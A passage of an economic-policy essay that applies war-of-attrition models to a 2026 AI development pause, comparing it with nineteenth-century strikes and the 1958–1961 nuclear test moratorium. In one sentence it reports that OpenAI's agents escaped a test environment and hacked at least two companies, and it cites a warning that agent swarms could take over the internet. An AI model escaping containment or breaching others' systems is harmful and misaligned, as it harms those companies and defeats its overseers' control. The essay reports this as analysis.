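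This is probably the best field evidence against the exponential equilibrium, especially because both sides could see these conditions. The odd predictions can still hold when costs are private if each side knows the other's break-even wait fairly precisely, but these strikes show no sign of the predicted patterns.

Strikes also lasted longer when the wage bill at stake was larger and when the two sides were evenly matched. The second finding fits Myatt's argument that a standoff between visibly unequal parties ends quickly.

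The study provides much less evidence about unequal stakes. Geraghty and Wiseman measure the prize by the disputed wage change, which is the same for both sides, so they can't test whether the side with more to gain holds out longer. They could observe this change only when workers won a raise or failed to stop a cut, so they had to exclude almost half of the wage strikes. They corrected for the resulting surplus of successful strikes, but had to assume that a strike for a raise works like a strike against a cut of the same size.

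Some of their cost measures are rough too. They use averages for an industry or a region instead of figures for individual firms. They also treat a high ratio of capital to labour as a sign that a firm can endure a strike at little cost, and admit that if it signals the opposite, their results would count against the model.

Many theories predict that the side with lower costs will win, so Geraghty and Wiseman also looked for evidence against the main alternatives. If firms endured strikes to prove that they couldn't afford high wages, each extra day should have noticeably lowered the wage they agreed to. Instead, it lowered each worker's daily wage by less than 0.14 cents. If a strike stopped all production, the average firm would have needed more than 16 months to recover the cost of one more day through lower wages.

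Newspaper reports suggest that both sides in strikes tried to appear stronger than they were. In 1883, coal owners in Pittsburgh said they did not care how long a strike lasted, while the miners insisted that the owners were desperate to resume work. Offering a compromise made a side look weak. In 1886, a representative of the Knights of Labor, a national union, approached employers in New Haven about a compromise. The employers refused to consider it, and the strikers surrendered later that day. In the early 1880s, fewer than 9% of strikes ended in compromise.

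Geraghty and Wiseman attribute this partly to a lack of impartial arbitrators and of trust that the other side would keep an agreement. There was also little surplus to divide. Compromise became more common later, as profits grew and the expense of long strikes became obvious.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in 1958. Unlike strikers and their employers, they all stopped doing something dangerous, as developers would in a pause.

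The Soviet Union halted first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing and calling on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a busy series of tests, whereas the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific, Operation Hardtack I. The Americans went ahead with 35 explosions. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva.

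All three countries tested more nuclear weapons before they stopped. The United States ran another series in Nevada and Britain ran one in the Pacific. The Soviet Union, which had said it would not stay bound if the others kept testing, resumed at the end of September and continued until 3 November. After that, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years, even though they had no treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later.

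The rush to test before the deadline suggests that there was some advantage in stopping later. But the Soviet Union probably gave up little at first by halting its tests in March, because scientists need months after a series of tests to study the results and prepare new devices. A developer that announced a pause a week after finishing a large training run would be in much the same position.

The first halt also didn't work like a concession in the model, because it didn't end the standoff and the Soviet Union reversed it after six months. The eventual moratorium looks more like two sides stopping on an agreed date, with some minor cheating, than like one side outlasting the other.

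Each side could usually detect the other's atmospheric tests from fallout and from instruments that picked up the blast. Small underground tests were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs concluded that a network of about 170 stations could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, but American data from tests that autumn soon made this look optimistic.

Each side found it much harder to observe how much the other lost by not testing. That loss depended on which new weapon designs needed testing and how badly the armed forces wanted them, and both were secret. Soviet leaders could learn something from the public argument in the United States, where the physicist Edward Teller and others campaigned to continue testing. American officials could not follow Soviet disagreements in the same way. In July 1961, Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer,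 told Khrushchev privately that resuming tests would be a mistake, and Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet Union also prepared a large series of tests during the moratorium and gave almost no warning before starting it.

The moratorium shows that rivals who distrust each other can pause without a treaty, and that the first to stop may be the one that loses least by stopping that month. But one case isn't enough to establish how often the side with less at stake stops first, because the exponential equilibrium gives every outcome some probability.

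We can use lab A and lab B to estimate how strongly a single case would favour one theory over the other. Lab A, which has half as much at stake as lab B, concedes first one time in three in the exponential equilibrium, but 93% of the time if each lab has a 1% chance of never conceding. If the side with less at stake conceded first, that would favour the theory in which some labs never concede by about three to one. If the other side conceded first, that would favour the exponential equilibrium by about ten to one.

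To use the moratorium this way, though, we would have to know which country had less at stake. The United States had carried out about twice as many tests by March 1958, so it could perhaps have accepted a freeze more easily. But it also had a full series of tests ready, which gave it more to gain from stopping second. It isn't clear which of these mattered more.

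## Whether the 2026 pause negotiations fit the model

The AI developers' own dealings in 2026 are another real case, though an unfinished one. They were negotiations only in a loose sense. Executives published essays, their rivals answered in public, and by early December one company had delayed a training run.

### From June to December

On 4 June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, as Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes their essay's conditional pledge that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that no single lab should decide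 the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

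On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

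The first announced delay came on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei outlined a possible law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days at first.

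Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

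### Would they stop if their rivals did?

The war of attrition model fits only if each developer would rather stop than build alone once its rivals have stopped. Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would carry on even if the others stopped. The June pledge is the most direct evidence against that reading, because it answers the question that Hassabis's remark at Davos left open. But Anthropic only said what it expected to do, and a lab that secretly meant to carry on would have good reason to say the same, since doing so might persuade its rivals to stop.

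In his later essays, Amodei asks for less than a pause. In September he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Altman and Brockman also want to keep building. So if the leading labs are in a standoff, it is over who slows down first and by how much.

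### What another month of racing costs

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was overtaking OpenAI. A company in that position might seem to lose nothing by holding out.

A lab that pauses training can still sell its existing models, however, so only the extra sales from newer models give it a reason to hold out. It must weigh those sales against the cost of training the models and its share of the growing danger. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, suggests that a pause would give overstretched labs a chance to recover what they have spent. If so, racing harms their finances as well as their safety.

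A lab has a better reason to hold out if it is pulling ahead of its rivals. Its position improves each month, and if that improvement is worth more than the added risk, it should never concede. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model while it was apparently ahead. Either its leaders think the danger outweighs the gains, or they gave up little by delaying.

Anthropic's announcement may have cost it little, judging by the stock market. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. By contrast, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped on the first trading day after the September statements. Investors may therefore fear an industry-wide slowdown more than a short delay at one company, although in the model the harm comes from going first. This evidence is thin, because Anthropic's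 shares had fallen below their offer price a week earlier and the essay contained other news.

The waiting cost has probably also risen during the year. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Such a warning raises the waiting cost for every lab that believes it. If the waiting cost doubled for both lab A and lab B, A would still win two times in three in the exponential equilibrium, but the average standoff would shrink from 3.3 months to 1.7. So it makes sense that the labs moved after a summer of incidents, but a shared increase in the waiting cost doesn't help predict which would move first.

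### One lab slows down and the race goes on

In the basic model, the first concession ends the standoff. Neither OpenAI's training pause in July nor Anthropic's delay in November did so. Clark and Favaro had expected this, writing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they wanted. In their view, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai also described the proposal as conditional and collective.

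A full pause would therefore be more like contests in which several parties must concede before anyone benefits. One version of the model predicts an early rush to stop, but this did not happen in June, probably because a lab that pauses is still exposed to whatever the others build.

Going first did work on one smaller matter, embedded evaluators. Altman called Amodei's plan for them a "great idea" and promised to adopt it within days. Amodei explains such cases in general as a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. If a lab gains staff and customers by going first, its stake is negative and it has no reason to wait.

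That explanation fits admitting evaluators better than it fits a long pause. A company can admit evaluators and still release its next model on time, but recruits and goodwill might not make up for the months of development lost to a pause. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

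OpenAI's approach would use a rule to decide who pauses first. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The most advanced lab would reach the limit first and have to stop there while the others caught up, so the leader would bear the heavier burden without a standoff.

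But the labs would first have to agree on the limit, and they could hold out over that instead. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer others. Pachocki himself noted that labs are hard to compare and that progress also occurs outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

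### Slowing by degrees

In the basic model, a concession is also visible, permanent and complete. Anthropic's delay was none of these. Amodei announced on 30 November that he had moved a training run from November to January, so rivals may have spent some weeks racing a lab that had already held back. The 14-day wait is even harder to observe because it concerns what Anthropic does with an AI model internally.

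Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to research on new capabilities and could shift some of that to serving customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year. Such disclosures would shorten the detection lag and let labs slow down by visible amounts instead of stopping.

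Anthropic's delay is temporary, although Amodei would extend it if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A temporary pause is less risky to start, because a lab whose rivals don't follow loses a few weeks rather than its competitive position. But it also puts less pressure on rivals, who can continue until it ends.

Amodei, describing Anthropic's commercial lead, called a six-week delay a very substantial concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland instead estimated how long it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and put that at two to three days. If both are right, Anthropic loses much more time than everybody else gains.

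The 14-day wait Anthropic accepted is also partial in length, at between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because they also use the AI Futures Project's model, their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

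In an extension of Gieczewski's model, a player can give up part of the prize and keep fighting over the rest. This helps the player only if it reduces the rival's reason to fight by more than the player's own. It never helps if both sides value every part in the same proportions, as with a pot of money.

Suppose a pause requires one lab to hold back its next release and one lab to open its training records to inspectors. Each lab hopes the other will do both. Lab A would lose 1 unit by holding back its release, and lab B would lose 7, because only B has a model ready. A would lose 4 units by opening its records, and B would lose 3. Each lab also loses 1 unit for every month it waits.

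| What the labs are still disputing | A's stake | B's stake | Who gives in if conditions change slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both burdens | 5 | 10 | A, so it bears both |
| Only the records, after A holds back its release | 4 | 3 | B, so it opens its records |

A volunteers to hold back a release, the burden it minds least, and so becomes the stronger party in the standoff over the remaining burdens. If holding back a release had instead made up half of each lab's stake, the remaining stakes would be 2.5 and 5, and A would still lose.

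Under this model, Anthropic's delay would strengthen its position only if Anthropic cared less about lost time than its rivals do, relative to the other issues in dispute. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that is true. If every lab values time about equally, delaying brings no advantage in the standoff. Anthropic may not have been seeking one. Amodei's stated reasons were better security and alignment, and a lab that delays an AI model for its own benefit is not making a concession.

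Gieczewski assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, so neither learns anything from the other's partial concession. When payoffs are private, he notes, rivals may take a partial concession as a sign of weakness. A rival that read the November essay that way might wait for a larger concession.

### Antitrust law, Washington and Beijing

A binding agreement to stop at the same moment would avoid the standoff, but it would be risky under American antitrust law because a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and that courts usually condemn competitors' agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them.

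The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A lab that pauses by itself faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact carries the greatest risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor, as in one version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, fall somewhere between. Felstead worries most that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause effective would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

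Safety might not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state lawsuits that federal regulators can't prevent.

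The law therefore discourages labs from stopping at the same time but leaves them free to stop one after another. This also puts them close to Gieczewski's extension, where neither side can make its concession conditional on the other's. He finds such conflicts harder to end than those in which the parties can bargain. Amodei agrees that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is true of steps it takes alone.

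Congress could remove the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. Lotz reported in November that power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. The prospect of a law gives developers another reason to hold out, because a law would spare each of them from going first.

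The executive branch has acted both for and against a slowdown. Trump rejected one for fear of losing ground to China, and David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Yet according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence also included support for steps like embedded evaluators. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that in June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The government can evidently stop a company from selling a model, but that is different from stopping it from training the next one.

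Chinese developers limit what an American pause could achieve. Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China, and Olson reported that people expected it to stay out of any voluntary slowdown. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On this view, American labs are competing over who goes first into a pause that could last a year at most, and that limit makes the pause less valuable to all of them.

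Lifland instead recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably an agreement with China. Pausing first would then be an opening move in a separate negotiation with China. Whether it would work depends on whether Chinese leaders would rather stop than build alone, which the events of 2026 don't show.

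### What rivals can see

The odd result about stakes holds only if each lab knows its rivals' break-even waits at least roughly. The table sorts the factors that determine a lab's break-even wait by whether rivals can observe them.

| Component | What it affects | Can rivals observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, profits and spending | Mainly the waiting cost | Yes, if the company is listed; otherwise partly, through leaks and press reports |
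| Release dates and announced delays | The stake, through how far behind going first would leave a lab | Yes, once announced |
| Unreleased capabilities | The stake | Only if the company discloses them |
| Computing power used to develop new capabilities | Both | Not without audited disclosures |
| Beliefs about the risk of disaster | Both | Only indirectly, from statements and costly actions |
| Pressure from investors and employees | Both | Partly, through share prices, petitions and resignations |

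Financial information is the easiest to observe and is getting easier. Anthropic listed its shares in November, while OpenAI has postponed its listing, so rivals now know more about Anthropic's finances than OpenAI's. Some technical information has also become public. Pachocki published a graph of how OpenAI's pretraining has improved, which rivals could previously only guess at.

A lab's beliefs about risk are much harder to verify than its finances. For a lab that expects a catastrophe, that risk may be the largest part of what it stands to lose by waiting. Two labs with identical finances could have very different break-even waits if one's leaders thought disaster likely and the other's did not. The known-stakes game therefore describes these companies poorly, at least for now.

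Gieczewski suggests that a credible financial disclosure can show what sustains a standoff. If each side is waiting because it is unsure of the other's finances, the disclosure could change the outcome or end the standoff immediately. If both are waiting to see how events turn out, it should have no effect. Anthropic's listing came less than two weeks before its announced delay, but this is not a clean test because Anthropic was both the company that disclosed and the one that delayed. The delay also did not end the race, and Amodei gave other reasons for it.

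He also predicts that a standoff is most likely to end right at the start in the exponential equilibrium, but rarely ends at once when its end depends on changing conditions, because conditions need time to turn against one side. The labs' slow movement from June to November looks more like the second pattern, but this is only an impression from a single standoff that has not ended.

### The lab that worries more

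Suppose two labs differ only in that one worries more about catastrophe, and everyone knows this. If the worry only makes each month of racing worse for that lab, the lab is in the same position as one that values a pause more. It usually holds out longer in the exponential equilibrium, but it usually pauses first if either lab might never concede or if each lab's exact losses from racing are private. In Gieczewski's model, it also gives in sooner when events turn against it, and at once if conditions change very slowly.

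Anthropic has the strongest public reputation for worrying. Olson notes that its founders left OpenAI over safety. Anthropic was the first leading lab to call for a pause mechanism and, in November, the first of the four to announce a delay that no incident prompted. This fits every theory except the exponential equilibrium. But common sense also predicts that the most worried lab slows down first, and OpenAI had paused training in July after its own breach. A six-week delay may also not count as conceding.

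Worry can also affect the stake. Felstead observes that each lab might consider itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab sees pausing first as more dangerous because it fears what a careless rival would do with the lead. If this fear doubles the harm it expects both from waiting and from pausing first, its break-even wait stays the same. If it mainly fears falling behind a careless rival, its break-even wait gets longer, and all of these predictions reverse.

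Amodei expresses both fears. He calls building AI too fast reckless, but warns that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. Predicting how long Anthropic would hold out therefore requires knowing how he weighs these two dangers against each other, not just that he worries a great deal. His public statements don't give a figure for either danger.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

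Critics have a simpler explanation for these calls, which is that they serve the leading labs' commercial interests. Sacks has dismissed them as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals would also help his business in the long run. The Conversation's article adds that costly safety standards could keep out smaller competitors, and that a pause could head off stricter laws.

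Amodei gives the critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would allow developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

The best reply is what Anthropic has done and asked for. It delayed a model without waiting for its rivals, which partly answers Sacks's dare, although Lifland's estimate suggests the delay was a small step. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may be a larger sacrifice. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and, as Mowshowitz notes, opposes letting companies escape liability just by complying with the new rules. A company that only wanted lighter regulation would be unlikely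 to ask for either.

One of the commercial explanations looks weak. The Conversation's article suggests that a pause could be a convenient excuse for AI models that have stopped improving much, but OpenAI's graph shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year.

The charge that a pause would protect the leader is more plausible, and it matters in the model even if Amodei is sincere. A pause that froze everyone's position would be worth more to the leader than to a company that hoped to overtake it. That company might prefer to keep building after the leader stopped. Terms that let the others catch up would make them more willing to stop but would be worse for the leader, so a leader that wants a joint pause may have to give up part of its lead.
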